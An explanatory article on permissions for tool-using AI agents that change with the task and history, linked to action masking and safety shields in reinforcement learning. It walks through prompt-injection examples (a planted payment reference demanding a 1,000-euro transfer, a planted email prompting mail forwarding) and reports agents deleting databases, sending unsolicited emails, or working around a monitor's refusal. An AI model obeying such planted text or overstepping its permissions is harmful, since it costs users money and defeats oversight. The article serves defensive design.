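# Permissions for AI agents that change with the situation

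## Why a fixed list of tools is not enough

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, functions that do things like read an email, list the transactions on a bank account or send a payment. The user types a request in ordinary language, and the model picks the functions that seem to serve the request. Permissions determine which functions the agent may run and with what arguments. In the simplest arrangement, a developer writes a list of allowed tools once, and it stays the same whatever the user asks for and whatever the agent reads while working. State-dependent permissions change with the user's request, the calls the agent has already made, and the results of those calls. The idea is older than language models. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, have long limited a program's actions according to the state it is in. Security researchers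 now build comparable limits for agents that call tools.

The model can reach the bank only through a second program, the host. Some of the text the model produces takes the form of a tool call, which is a request to run a named function with given arguments, such as `send_money(recipient, amount)`. The host runs the function. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a permission system built mainly at Google, describes the cycle. The host sends the model the user's request and the record of earlier calls and their results. The model replies with another call or ends the task. If it replies with a call, the host runs it, adds the result to the record and repeats the cycle.

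For example, a user might ask a banking assistant to "refund the person who sent me money last week". The model first proposes `list_transactions()`. The host runs it and returns a few lines of text, one of which shows 50 euros from Maria on Tuesday. The model then proposes `send_money("Maria", 50)`, the host runs that too, and the model reports that the refund is done. Before running each call, the host can step in. The part of the host that does this is the monitor, which compares each proposed call with a permission rule that defines what the agent may do.

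### The refund and the inbox summary

Suppose the assistant can also read email, and the next day its user types "summarize my inbox". That task requires no payment. If the model calls `send_money` anyway, perhaps because text in an email misled it, the user loses money. Tiffany and colleagues compare these two requests to show that no fixed list handles both. The assistant needs `send_money` to make refunds, but having it available during the inbox summary exposes the user to theft.

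Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, showed both failures in a small experiment. They gave an assistant file and email tools on a Linux machine and wrote 20 tasks for it. On average over five trials, it completed 14.0 tasks with no restrictions, none under a fixed rule that blocked every call that changes anything, and 12.2 under a fixed rule that blocked only deletion. The last rule did not stop inappropriate calls. To test for these, they planted an email asking for all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities, and an unrestricted agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort mail. Their own system, Conseca, writes a new rule for each request. With it, the agent completed 12.0 tasks, and the forwarding was refused except where the user had asked the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. The experiment is better evidence that the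 dilemma exists than of its size, because the zero is partly due to the choice of tasks, all of which required some change to a file or mailbox, and because the model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, is now very old.

Writing a new list for each request solves part of the problem. The inbox summary gets a list without `send_money`, and the refund gets one with `list_transactions` and `send_money`. But such a list, called an allowlist, contains only tool names, so during the refund it would let the agent send any amount to any account. The recipient and the amount are unknown until the agent has read the transactions, so no one can fix these arguments in advance, and the permission has to depend on what the agent has found out.

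| Proposed call | Fixed list with `send_money` | Fixed list without it | Allowlist for each task | Rule that uses the history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inbox summary: pay a stranger | allow | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| Refund: pay last week's sender the right amount | allow | refuse | allow | allow |
| Refund: pay a stranger | allow | refuse | allow | refuse |

A state-dependent permission is then a function:

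permission(task, history, proposed call) → allow, refuse or ask

The state is everything a rule's answer may depend on, including the task, the history of earlier calls and their results, and other facts such as the time of day or the user's identity. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) already mentioned a user who wants a file to be open only on weekdays between nine and four. A rule is stateful if its answer depends on the history. An allowlist for each task is state-dependent but not stateful, because it uses the task and ignores the history. When a rule's answer is "ask", the host pauses and puts the call to a person.

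### States and actions in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has a standard mathematical form for this, the Markov decision process. Stappert, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research*, define it by six parts:

- a set of states S;
- a set of actions A;
- a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state once the program has taken an action in the current one;
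- a reward function;
- an initial state;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

In a stock-keeping problem, the state might be the goods in the warehouse, and the action might be the size of the next order. "Markov" means that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the current state and action. Training produces a learned policy, a function that gives each action a probability in each state. The goal is to maximize the expected sum of discounted rewards.

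Textbook versions of Markov decision processes usually offer the same actions in every state. *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy, 2026) points out that this is a convenience. The classical theory can give each state s its own action set A(s), but this makes the notation heavier. Graphics processors work fastest on arrays of a fixed shape, so practitioners keep every action in the array and add an action mask, a table of ones and zeros that marks which actions are available in each state. A(s) contains exactly the actions a for which the mask's entry m(s, a) is 1.

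The refund fits this form only if the state includes the agent's own history. A state that recorded only account balances would be the same before and after the agent read the transaction list, yet the right answer to `send_money("Maria", 50)` would change. Once the record of calls and results is part of s, the permission is again a function of the current state, but there are then far too many states to list in a table. Tool calls also carry free arguments, so nobody can list all the possible actions and mark each one. The monitor therefore computes its answer for each call when the agent makes it.

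An action can be missing from the available set because it is invalid, meaning it cannot work in the current state, such as cancelling a scheduled payment that does not exist. It can also be forbidden, meaning someone has ruled it out even though it would work, such as paying a stranger from the user's account. Stappert and colleagues give a business example of forbidden actions, using a rule of thumb that a firm should produce at most twice the previous period's demand. The factory could make more, but the mask excludes this because the surplus would probably not sell. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the mask leaves only actions that a check has proved safe.

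The literature often uses the same notation for excluding invalid actions and excluding forbidden ones. Stappert and colleagues use A(s) for the actions that remain after masking, whichever reason the others were masked for. In *VAM* (2026), a study of masking in chess, A(s) holds the actions that the environment admits, and the mask is the subset of A(s) that is currently allowed. This second notation is more useful for tool-using agents because the two kinds of action fail differently. If the monitor lets an invalid call through, the bank will normally return an error and the agent has wasted a step, whereas a forbidden call that gets through can lose the user's money. A program can in principle compute which actions are valid from the environment, though Reboul and colleagues describe engineering problems where each check may need an extensive simulation. It can't compute which actions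 to forbid from the environment alone, because that depends on what the user wants.

### Where unwanted calls come from

According to Tiffany and colleagues, agents have emptied users' inboxes, deleted production databases and run commands that an attacker controlled. These actions may result from an attack, an error, or a well-meaning attempt to get past an obstacle.

The attack is prompt injection, in which someone plants text in content that the agent will read and words it so that the model takes it for an instruction. In the refund example, a stranger could transfer one cent and write in the payment reference that the assistant must first send 1,000 euros to a certain account. When the agent lists the transactions, it receives that sentence along with the names and amounts. Language models receive both instructions and data as text. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues observed in *AgentDojo*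 (2024) that the models have no formal way to tell the two apart. If the planted text succeeds, the agent is hijacked, meaning that the attacker chooses the calls it proposes. Developers have trained models to resist such text, but Tiffany and colleagues still consider even the best safeguards vulnerable.

AgentDojo is a benchmark of 97 user tasks in four simulated settings (office work, the messaging service Slack, travel booking and banking). Pairing these tasks with attackers' goals produces 629 attack cases. Code checks the outcome of each case to see whether the user and the attacker got what they wanted. Tiffany and colleagues count 949 cases in the version they use, which includes further attack goals for the office setting, added later from an adaptation called *agentdojo inspect*.

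An agent can make mistakes without an attacker, because a model can misread a tool's output or lose track of its aim over a long task. The banking assistant might mistake a payment from last month for one from last week, or send the refund twice.

Improvised workarounds are harder to classify because the agent is still pursuing the user's goal. Tiffany and colleagues cite a web-browsing agent that collected the site owner's contact details and sent unsolicited emails after its search returned "not found". An agent may also look for a way around a refusal by the monitor.

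The monitor does not need to identify the cause of a call, because `send_money` to the wrong account looks the same whether an attacker, a misreading or excessive persistence produced it. The cause does matter to whoever writes the rule, because an attacker searches for gaps in it, while an error falls into one only by chance. A rule that stops nearly all errors may therefore stop few attacks.

### Least privilege and the reference monitor

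Computer security faced the same distinction between accident and attack half a century ago. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) reported to the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. He complained that operating system makers had assumed a benign environment and built controls that contained only accidents and errors. He was worried about the malicious user, who, he wrote in the second volume, already has access to the system. Barriers against outsiders do not stop such a person. A hijacked agent is in much the same position, since it works inside the user's accounts with the user's rights.

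Anderson proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, another program or a device against a list of what that program's user may do. He required the checking mechanism to be tamperproof, always invoked, and small enough to analyze and test completely. GCOS III, a Honeywell operating system of the time, met none of these requirements. Several penetration exercises against it had succeeded, which Anderson took as sufficient evidence that it protected itself poorly. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check switched off, even when acting for a user. The operating system could not serve as the checking mechanism instead, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to verify.

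For a tool-using agent, the monitor in the host takes this role. The agent must not be able to edit the rule or reach the bank except through the host. The language model is much too large and unpredictable to meet the third requirement, which is a reason to do the checking in ordinary code. Tsai and Bagdasarian do this in Conseca, where planted text cannot change how the monitor evaluates a call, even if it misleads the model. However, a monitor can only withhold calls, so it cannot help if an injection causes the model to abandon the refund. Tiffany and colleagues accept this limit for their system.

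Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles for protecting information in computers three years after Anderson. One of them, complete mediation, is that "every access to every object must be checked for authority". They add that designers should be suspicious of any scheme that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. A fixed list of tools is an extreme case of a remembered result. Another principle, fail-safe defaults, is to start from no access and state the conditions for granting it. A mistake in such a rule tends to block something legitimate, which somebody soon notices, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions tends to let something through, which may go unnoticed.

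Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege, every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". An administrator can work out that set once for a payroll program, which has one job, but a general assistant gets a new job with each request, and the privileges it needs also change during the job. An agent handling a refund, for example, needs no right to pay anyone until it has read the transactions. It then needs the right to make one payment, and after that payment has gone through it no longer needs any payment rights. Taken literally, the principle already requires permissions that depend on the state of the task.

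The same paper warns that changing permissions are much harder to get right than fixed ones. Withdrawing access while someone is using a file may disrupt legitimate work, but waiting until they finish may expose what the owner wanted to protect. It is also harder to determine what a changing rule permits. Saltzer and Schroeder explain that to find out whether a user named O'Hara could read a certain file, one must ask whether he has access now, whether he can change the record of who has access, and whether he can change who may edit that record. Similarly, when an agent's permissions depend on the situation, one must ask who can influence that situation. If a rule lets the agent pay anyone who sent money last week, a thief can qualify by sending one cent, so the rule must also limit the payment to the amount he sent.

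## Masking invalid actions in reinforcement learning

Action masks are common in programs that learn to play video games, where the list of actions is long and the rules exclude most of it at any moment. In Dota 2 the list has 1,837,080 entries, and an action picked at random will typically be invalid, such as buying an item the player cannot afford. Huang and Ontañón (2020) give this figure in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*. They noticed that earlier work used masks but described them in only a few sentences. Their paper sets out the procedure and compares it with penalizing invalid choices. Later researchers have asked why agents learn slowly without a mask, and what happens when an agent trains with a mask that is then removed.

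### From scores to probabilities

The learned policy is usually a neural network that gives every action a score, including the invalid ones. The mask comes in between the scores and the choice:

1. The program computes the mask from the current state.
2. The network computes a score, or logit, for each action.
3. The program replaces the score of every masked action with minus infinity, or in practice with a large negative number such as −100,000,000.
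4. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum.
5. The program draws an action with these probabilities, carries it out, and later uses the rewards to update the network.

Take three actions with scores 2, 1 and 0, and suppose the first is invalid.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2 | 1 | 0 |
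| e to the power of the score | 7.389 | 2.718 | 1 |
| Probability without a mask | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Score with action 1 masked | −∞ | 1 | 0 |
| Probability with action 1 masked | 0 | 0.731 | 0.269 |

Without the mask, the exponentials add up to 11.107, so action 1 has a probability of 7.389 / 11.107 = 0.665. With the mask, the first exponential is zero and the sum is 3.718. Action 2 is still 2.718 times as likely as action 3, so the mask doesn't change the relative probabilities of the valid actions.

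Hou, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Use of Invalid Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that one can get the same result by computing the unmasked probabilities, setting the invalid ones to zero and dividing the rest by their sum. In this example, that again gives 0.245 / 0.335 = 0.731. Both methods need at least one valid action in every state, because otherwise the sum is zero. Hou and colleagues suggest ensuring this by adding an action that does nothing.

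### Why the update is still a policy gradient

Policy gradient methods let the agent act, record the rewards that follow each action, and adjust the network so that actions with better results become more likely. The policy gradient is the direction that raises the expected reward fastest. Each action contributes its return (the discounted sum of the rewards that follow) times the gradient of the logarithm of its probability. When a softmax converts the network's scores into probabilities, that gradient is 1 − p for the score of the action taken, where p is that action's probability, and −q for the score of any other action, where q is that other action's probability.

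Suppose the agent in the example takes action 2 and the return is 1. With the masked probabilities, the update changes the three scores by amounts proportional to 0, +0.269 and −0.269, so the score of the invalid action stays the same. With the unmasked probabilities, the changes would be proportional to −0.665, +0.755 and −0.090.

Huang and Ontañón justify the masked update by treating the mask as part of the learned policy. The theorem behind these methods assumes that the agent acts according to the same policy that the update improves, and it requires that policy's probabilities to be a differentiable function of the network's parameters. In any given state, masking either leaves a score unchanged or replaces it with a constant. Both operations are differentiable, so the masked probabilities meet this requirement. The update is therefore the exact policy gradient of the masked policy,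 but the proof gives no guarantee about how the same network would act without its mask.

*Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (Lassoued, Lier and Schwung, 2026) points out that, with masking, training lowers the probability of a valid action that turns out badly but doesn't correct invalid actions, so the network gets no signal about which actions are invalid.

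Huang and Ontañón also tried a "naive" version, in which the agent draws its action from the masked probabilities but the program updates the network with the unmasked ones. It earned about as much reward as proper masking, and more on one map. But each update changed the learned policy far more, and on the largest map the agent needed 49 percent of the training time to solve the task, compared with 18 percent under proper masking.

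### Masks compared with penalties

The usual alternative to masking is to let the agent choose any action and subtract a penalty from its reward when the action is invalid. Huang and Ontañón compared the two methods in μRTS, a small real-time strategy game in which a worker harvests resources and carries them to a base. Each harvest and each delivery earned one point, and an episode lasted at most 200 steps. An action had eight components, including the unit to command, what it should do and in which direction. The agent chose a unit by picking its square on the map, and usually only two squares held a unit it could command. A random choice of square was therefore right one time in eight on a 4×4 map and about one time in 290 on a 24×24 map.

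They trained agents for 500,000 steps with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common policy gradient algorithm, and averaged the results over four runs. The table gives the points per episode at the end of training.

| Map | Mask | No penalty | Penalty 0.01 | Penalty 0.1 | Penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 40.0 | 30.3 | 40.0 | 30.0 | 0.0 |
| 10×10 | 40.0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 16×16 | 40.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
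| 24×24 | 40.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

The masked agents found their first reward within 0.1 percent of the training time on every map. The unmasked agents usually took 0.4 to 3.4 percent, and on the larger maps they never learned the task. With no penalty for invalid choices on the 24×24 map, nearly all of the unmasked agent's 200 choices per episode named a square without a usable unit. With a penalty of 1 on the smallest map, the agent stopped making invalid choices but also harvested nothing.

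Part of the gap is in learning speed. When Hou and colleagues repeated the comparison with a million training steps, agents trained with a penalty of 0.01 earned more than 30 points on the 10×10 map as well. They still did poorly on the two larger maps.

In principle, a large enough penalty has the same effect as a mask. *VAM* formalizes this for the case where an invalid action also ends the episode. As the penalty grows without limit, the probability that the best learned policy chooses an invalid action goes to zero. But this result describes the end point of training, and in μRTS the largest penalty gave the worst results because it discouraged exploration. Reboul and colleagues also object that penalties make the agent slow to learn which actions are valid. Validity is fixed, so one attempt can settle it, but a penalty mixes it into the reward, which is noisy and needs averaging.

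Lassoued and colleagues found that masking helped even without penalties, in a factory scheduling problem with 15 jobs, 15 machines and random breakdowns. When their unmasked agent chose an invalid action, the program replaced it with a random valid one. That agent's reward fluctuated more during training and ended lower than the masked agent's.

### How valid actions get suppressed

The wasted steps are one reason learning is slow. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) identifies another. For example, an agent might have to walk right along a corridor and descend a staircase at the far end. In the corridor, "descend" does nothing and walking right is better, so each update lowers the score of "descend". Because the network uses the same parameters in every state, the score also falls at the staircase, where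 the agent has never been. By the time it arrives, it has almost no chance of choosing "descend".

They prove a bound for a simplified network. A state s has a vector of features φ(s), and the score of action a is the inner product of φ(s) with a weight vector w_a that belongs to the action. Let s* be a state that the agent hasn't visited yet, and let a be an action that is valid there but invalid in every state visited so far. Each update lowers the score of a at s* by

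κ = η φ(s*) · E[c(s) φ(s)]

where η is the learning rate, E is the average over visited states, and c(s) is the probability of a in state s times the amount by which a is worse there than the agent's average choice. Let K be the sum of these decreases over all updates so far, and n the number of actions, each of which starts with probability 1/n. Then

probability of a at s* ≤ e^(−K) / n

When the score of action a drops by K, the exponential of that score is multiplied by e^(−K). The score changes of all the actions at s* add up to zero, so, because the exponential function is convex, the sum of the exponentials cannot fall below its starting value. The probability of a is its exponential divided by this sum, so it falls to at most e^(−K) times its starting value.

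The theorem has two conditions:

- In every visited state, the invalid action is worse than the best valid one by some margin.
- The features of s* overlap with those of the visited states, so that the inner product in the formula for κ is positive.

The first condition holds in most games, since an action that does nothing wastes a step. It may also explain why large penalties did so badly in μRTS. A penalty makes the invalid action worse, which increases c(s) and speeds up the suppression, though Zabounidis and colleagues did not test this. They measured the overlap as the correlation between the network's internal features in states where an action was valid and states where it was not, and report values between 0.4 and 0.8 during training.

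Their main test was Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions and nine floors. "Descend" is valid only on a ladder leading down, and only after the agent has killed eight monsters on that floor. The action starts with a probability of 1/43, or about 0.023. In training without a mask, its probability in states where it was valid fell below 0.0001 within 50 million steps. With a mask it stayed at roughly 0.5 or higher. If the bound were exact, a fall to 0.0001 would correspond to

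K = ln(0.02326 / 0.0001) = ln(232.6) ≈ 5.4

This expresses the observed fall in the theorem's terms and is not an independent measurement of K. The match is also loose because the theorem covers only the time before the first visit, and measuring a probability in a valid state requires some agent to have reached that state.

A common remedy for premature certainty is an entropy bonus, a small reward for keeping the probabilities spread out. Zabounidis and colleagues show that it keeps the suppressed probability from falling below exp(−r / (β(1 − γ))), where r is the largest reward, β the size of the bonus and γ the discount factor. With a reward of 1 and the values they used for their largest network (β = 0.002 and γ = 0.999), this limit is e^(−500,000), which is too low to offer any protection in practice.

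The suppression was temporary. The probability of "descend" stayed below 0.01 for more than 100 million steps, then recovered once the agent had reached ladders often enough to relearn the action's value. After a billion steps, the unmasked agent with the largest network scored 43.9, compared with 45.6 for the masked agent. In Craftax-Classic, a simpler version with 17 actions and one floor, the unmasked agent scored slightly higher, at 19.2 compared with 18.9. Training without a mask therefore mostly makes learning slower, and the delay is longest for actions that are necessary but rarely valid.

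### Removing the mask after training

An agent may have to work without the mask it trained with, for example when a robot trained in a simulator that could compute the valid actions is used outside it. Software makes it easy to remove the mask. For example, the implementation of masked PPO in the SB3-Contrib library requires masks only during learning. Researchers disagree about how well agents perform without the mask.

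Huang and Ontañón also tested their masked agents without the mask. Scores fell from 40 on every map to 33.5, 25.9, 17.3 and 17.4, from the smallest map to the largest. On the largest map, the agents chose an invalid square about 150 times per episode. Huang and Ontañón concluded that the agents could still behave usefully and did much better than agents trained with penalties. The comparison holds on the three larger maps, but on the smallest, agents trained with a penalty of 0.01 scored the full 40 points. The mask also covered only two of the eight components of an action, so the agents had already learned to handle the other six without it.

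Zabounidis and colleagues report that their masked agent with the largest network scored 45.6 in Craftax with the true mask and −0.9 without it. However, the −0.9 comes from a comparison in which agents used masks they predicted themselves, and this agent had never had the part of the network that predicts masks. An appendix gives this as the reason for the collapse. The paper does not specify what replaced the missing predictions, so the agent may have had a meaningless mask instead of none.

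Craftax gives at least 1 point for any achievement and takes away 0.1 for each lost health point, so an agent scores −0.9 if it loses nine health points and achieves nothing. Three quite different networks all got this score, with almost no variation between runs. This looks more like the result of blocking useful actions than of three learned policies each getting worse. The fall from 45.6 to −0.9 and the fall from 40 to 17 should not be compared as if they came from the same test.

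There is better evidence that removing the mask does harm. In the same study, the masked network gave "descend" a probability of 0.3 to 0.5 in states where it was invalid, so without a mask it would waste many of its steps. Hou and colleagues repeated Huang and Ontañón's test in the same game with the same kind of update. Once they removed the mask, their agents earned a little reward on the smallest map and none on the other three. It is unclear why the two studies differ so much. Hou and colleagues trained for twice as long, which may have given the uncorrected scores of invalid actions more time to drift as the rest of the network changed, but nobody has tested this.

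Agents keep more of their ability after the mask is removed if training prepares them for its removal. Hou and colleagues found that agents trained with the naive update, which Huang and Ontañón had thought unstable, scored about 30 points without the mask. They explain this by showing that the naive gradient equals the masked gradient plus a term that changes the probability of invalid actions. This explanation is incomplete, because the term lowers that probability only after a better result than expected and raises it after a worse one. If the agent's expectations were exact, the two effects would cancel on average in every state, so the benefit must come from errors in those expectations or from repeated updates on the same data.

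Another of their methods did best without the mask. The agent acts with the mask, but the program reweights the agent's experience to improve the unmasked learned policy directly.

### Training a network to predict the mask

If the true mask will be missing later, the network can learn to predict it. Zabounidis and colleagues call this feasibility classification. They add a small output for each action that estimates the probability that the action is valid in the current state. During training the true mask still governs what the agent does, and it also supplies the right answers for these outputs. Later, the program allows every action with an estimate above 0.5. The training objective is

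total loss = PPO loss + λ × classification loss

with λ = 10 in the main experiments.

In Craftax, usually only five to eight of the 43 actions are valid, so a classifier could be right more than 80 percent of the time by calling every action invalid. The first version of the classification loss is focal loss, which counters this by giving little weight to actions the classifier already gets right with confidence. If p is the probability the classifier gives to the right answer, each action adds −(1 − p)² ln p to the loss. This is 0.17 when p is 0.5 and 0.001 when p is 0.9.

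Focal loss treats a mistake about an action the agent would never choose like a mistake about its favorite. The second version, called KL-balanced, therefore also weights each action by

w = π(a|s) × |ln π_true(a|s) − ln π_pred(a|s)|

where π(a|s) is the action's probability in the learned policy, and π_true and π_pred are its probabilities under the true and the predicted mask. A mistake counts for more if it would change what the agent does. For this calculation the program gives masked actions a score of −20 instead of minus infinity, because the logarithm of zero is infinite.

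The table shows Craftax scores for three networks: a plain one without memory, a recurrent one that carries information from step to step, and a larger hybrid. The last two columns are for the same networks trained with the mask and the KL-balanced loss.

| Network | Trained without a mask | Trained with a mask, true mask in the test | With classification, true mask in the test | With classification, predicted mask in the test |
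|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 26.9 | 30.4 | 28.7 | 28.6 |
| Recurrent | 36.7 | 38.3 | 38.1 | 36.4 |
| Hybrid | 43.9 | 45.6 | 48.8 | 43.2 |

With focal loss alone, the hybrid scored only 21.2 under its predicted mask, so the weighting matters a great deal. Zabounidis and colleagues report a 2 percent loss from doing without the true mask, but that figure compares the hybrid's 43.2 with the 43.9 of an agent trained without any mask. The hybrid scored 48.8 with the true mask, so giving that mask up lowers its score by 11 percent. They also report that classification improves the agent even when the true mask is available, but this holds only for the hybrid. The other two networks scored slightly lower with classification.

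The classifier's predictions were right 99 percent of the time. If that is an average over all actions and states, a mask covering 43 actions still has a wrong entry about every second or third step. By the end of training, an agent that never had a mask did about as well as one with a predicted mask. But the classifier speeds up early learning and gives people an explicit record of what the agent treats as valid, which they can inspect and correct.

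Lassoued and colleagues propose a simpler method without a separate classifier. They add the total probability of invalid actions, multiplied by a constant, to the loss, so that the network learns to avoid those actions by itself. They use this penalty only for the factory's lasting rules, such as the order of operations within a job. They still handle machine breakdowns with an external mask, since a breakdown is an outside event and there is no use in learning it. Their experiments don't isolate the effect of the penalty. The penalty also lowers the scores of invalid actions through shared parameters, which is the mechanism behind suppression, so it might suppress rarely valid actions in states the agent hasn't seen yet.

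### When the mask is expensive to compute

All of these methods need a program that can compute the true mask during training. Reboul and colleagues study problems where computing the mask takes too long, such as engineering design tasks that need a simulation for each check. The agent then has to learn which actions are valid by trying them, and an invalid action ends the episode.

In this model, each action in each state has known features and a hidden score, a weighted sum of those features. The action is valid if the score is positive, and trying it reveals the score exactly. A few attempts can therefore show whether many untried actions are valid. Suppose there are two features, and an action with features (1, 0) has a score of 0.3, while one with features (0, 1) has a score of −0.5. The weights must be 0.3 and −0.5, so an action with features (1, 1) has a score of −0.2, and the agent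 can tell that it is invalid without trying it. In general, with d features, an agent that avoids every action it can already work out is invalid makes at most d mistakes, however many states and actions there are.

The simplest algorithm keeps track of every mask that fits the results so far, and in each episode acts as if the most favorable one were true. If an episode has H steps and each step gives a reward of at most 1, the agent's total reward falls short of that of an agent that knew the mask from the start by at most d × H. No algorithm can do much better in the worst case, because on some problems every algorithm falls short by at least (d − 1) × H / 4 over enough episodes.

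Most problems are not the worst case, and in them it helps to choose where to try a doubtful action. Suppose the same doubtful action, with identical features, is available both at the beginning of an episode and at the end of a long, safe route with high reward. A failed attempt at the beginning loses the whole episode, while one at the end loses a single step and reveals just as much. The optimistic algorithm still tries the action at the beginning, because success there would bring slightly more reward. Reboul and colleagues' second algorithm, λ-planning, looks for the route with the lowest ratio between the reward it might give up and the probability of reaching an action whose validity is still unknown.

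They compared the two algorithms on 1,000 small random problems in which the mask changed after the agent had learned an earlier one. Knowing that the new mask was close to the old one helped both algorithms. λ-planning lost less reward than the other algorithm except in the problems with the fewest features, and its advantage shrank as the possible change in the mask grew.

The guarantees depend on exact scores and well-chosen features. The method also learns by making mistakes, which is acceptable when a mistake means a rejected design. An agent can't learn which actions are forbidden this way, because even a trial payment to a stranger would do the damage.

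## Masking unsafe actions, and how the learner responds

A program has to work out beforehand which actions could lead to harm if it is to keep an agent from ever trying a forbidden one. Most research on this concerns vehicles, robots and other machines that could do damage while they learn. The restriction also affects what the agent learns. Some training algorithms ignore it, and others lead the agent to places where it does not apply.

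### Deriving the safe actions

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* defines safe actions using a set of states to avoid and a model of the dynamics, which gives the states that each action could lead to. An action is safe if none of the states it could lead to is in that set and all of them offer another safe action. An agent that starts with a safe action available and takes only safe actions will therefore always have one available until the episode ends.

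*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) calls a program that enforces such a restriction a shield. One of its examples is a hot water tank that holds 100 liters. Each second, 0 to 1 liters flow out, and 1 to 2 liters flow in if the valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry. The valve must also stay in each new position for at least three seconds, to limit wear. The agent operates the valve and tries to save energy.

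Suppose the valve is closed and the tank holds 94 liters. Opening the valve can raise the level only to 96 in the first second, which seems safe, but the valve then has to stay open for two more seconds. The table gives the highest possible levels.

| Level when the valve opens | After 1 second | After 2 seconds | After 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93 | 95 | 97 | 99 |
| 94 | 96 | 98 | 100 |
| 97 | 99 | 101 | 103 |

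A one-step check would allow opening the valve when the tank holds up to 97 liters, but the shield forbids opening it above 93. The shield also keeps the valve open until the tank holds at least 4 liters, because three seconds of outflow could empty a tank that held 3.

To find these limits, the program treats the problem as a game between the agent and the tank:

1. It combines the model and the safety rule into one set of states, which record the water level and how long the valve has been in its position.
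2. It marks every state that breaks the rule as lost.
3. It also marks a state as lost if every available action could lead to a lost state, and repeats this step until it finds no more.
4. In each remaining state, it allows the actions that cannot lead to a lost state.

The game for the tank had 602 states, and the program built the shield in less than a second. The shield blocks an action only if some tank that fits the model could then break the rule no matter what the agent does next.

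Whether the agent may close the valve depends on both the water level and when the valve opened. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore let the learner see the shield's state as well. *VAM* similarly makes the current mask part of the state.

This method suits small problems with discrete states. For machines with continuous states, researchers often compute a region where the machine can always stay by choosing a suitable action, despite any disturbance within fixed bounds. Building the model is becoming easier. The software in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates it from a simulated grid world and computes the shield once, before training. Its shields can limit the risk of an accident, such as slipping off a path into lava, instead of ruling it out.

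### Masking, replacement and projection

A program can apply the safe action set before or after the agent chooses:

- With masking, the program computes the whole safe set, and the agent chooses from it.
- With replacement, the agent chooses freely and the program checks that one action. If it is unsafe, the program substitutes a random safe action or a fixed fallback such as braking.
- With projection, the agent also chooses freely, but the program replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one.

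For example, a car might be able to steer between −10 and 10 degrees, but only −4 to 4 is safe at the moment. The table shows what happens to two proposed angles.

| Method | Proposal: 7 degrees | Proposal: 3 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Masking, by shrinking the whole range | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| Replacement with a random safe action | anything from −4 to 4 | 3 |
| Replacement with a fixed fallback of 0 | 0 | 3 |
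| Projection | 4 | 3 |

Replacement needs the least information, since one safe fallback action is enough. Masking discrete actions requires checking every action. Projection requires a measure of distance, which discrete actions often lack, and small numerical errors can leave its optimization problem without a solution. Projection also makes the agent try actions on the edge of the safe set far more often than others. In the experiments in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, this often left few safe actions for the next step.

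Alshiekh and colleagues tried applying shields both before and after the agent chose an action. In one version the agent ranked several actions, and the shield executed the highest-ranked safe one. Their shielded agents never broke the safety rules and usually learned faster. In the Atari game Seaquest, the shield made no difference to the score.

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* compared all three methods on balancing a pendulum and stabilizing a simulated quadrotor (a drone with four rotors), with five training algorithms and ten runs each. None of the methods allowed a safety violation, while unrestricted agents still committed some after training converged. On the quadrotor, replacement with random safe actions earned the most reward on average and intervened least. A penalty for each intervention improved both replacement and projection. But in one of Alshiekh and colleagues' grid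 worlds, the agent found the best route only without a penalty.

Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, explain why projection in particular needs a penalty. In the steering example, proposals of 5, 7 and 9 degrees all become 4 and earn the same reward. If the best angle is 3, an agent that proposes 7 gets no signal that it should steer less. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing. A penalty proportional to the squared size of the correction restores the signal, because the penalty for proposing 7 is nine times the penalty for proposing 5.

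The severity of aliasing depends on where the projection sits. If it is part of the environment, a second network called the critic has to learn from experience that unsafe proposals projected to the same action have the same value, and its errors may leave the agent a usable gradient. If the projection is the last layer of the agent's own network, the gradient toward the safe set is exactly zero. Markgraf and colleagues found that aliasing did more harm in the second design, but that with suitable penalties this design matched or beat the first on a range of tasks.

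### Masks for continuous actions

Masking may have done worse on the quadrotor because the safe set had to be a box with sides parallel to the axes and the same center as the full action space. On a quadrotor that moves in a plane, lift depends on the sum of two thrusts and rotation on their difference, so the safe combinations form a slanted shape that such a box fits poorly.

Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024), in *Excluding the Irrelevant*, developed three masks for convex safe sets, which contain the straight line between any two of their points. The ray mask moves every action toward the center c of the safe set:

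masked action = c + (d_safe / d_all) × (a − c)

Here a is the proposed action, and d_safe and d_all are the distances from c, in the direction of a, to the edge of the safe set and the edge of the full action space. In the steering example, this gives 0 + (4/10) × 7 = 2.8.

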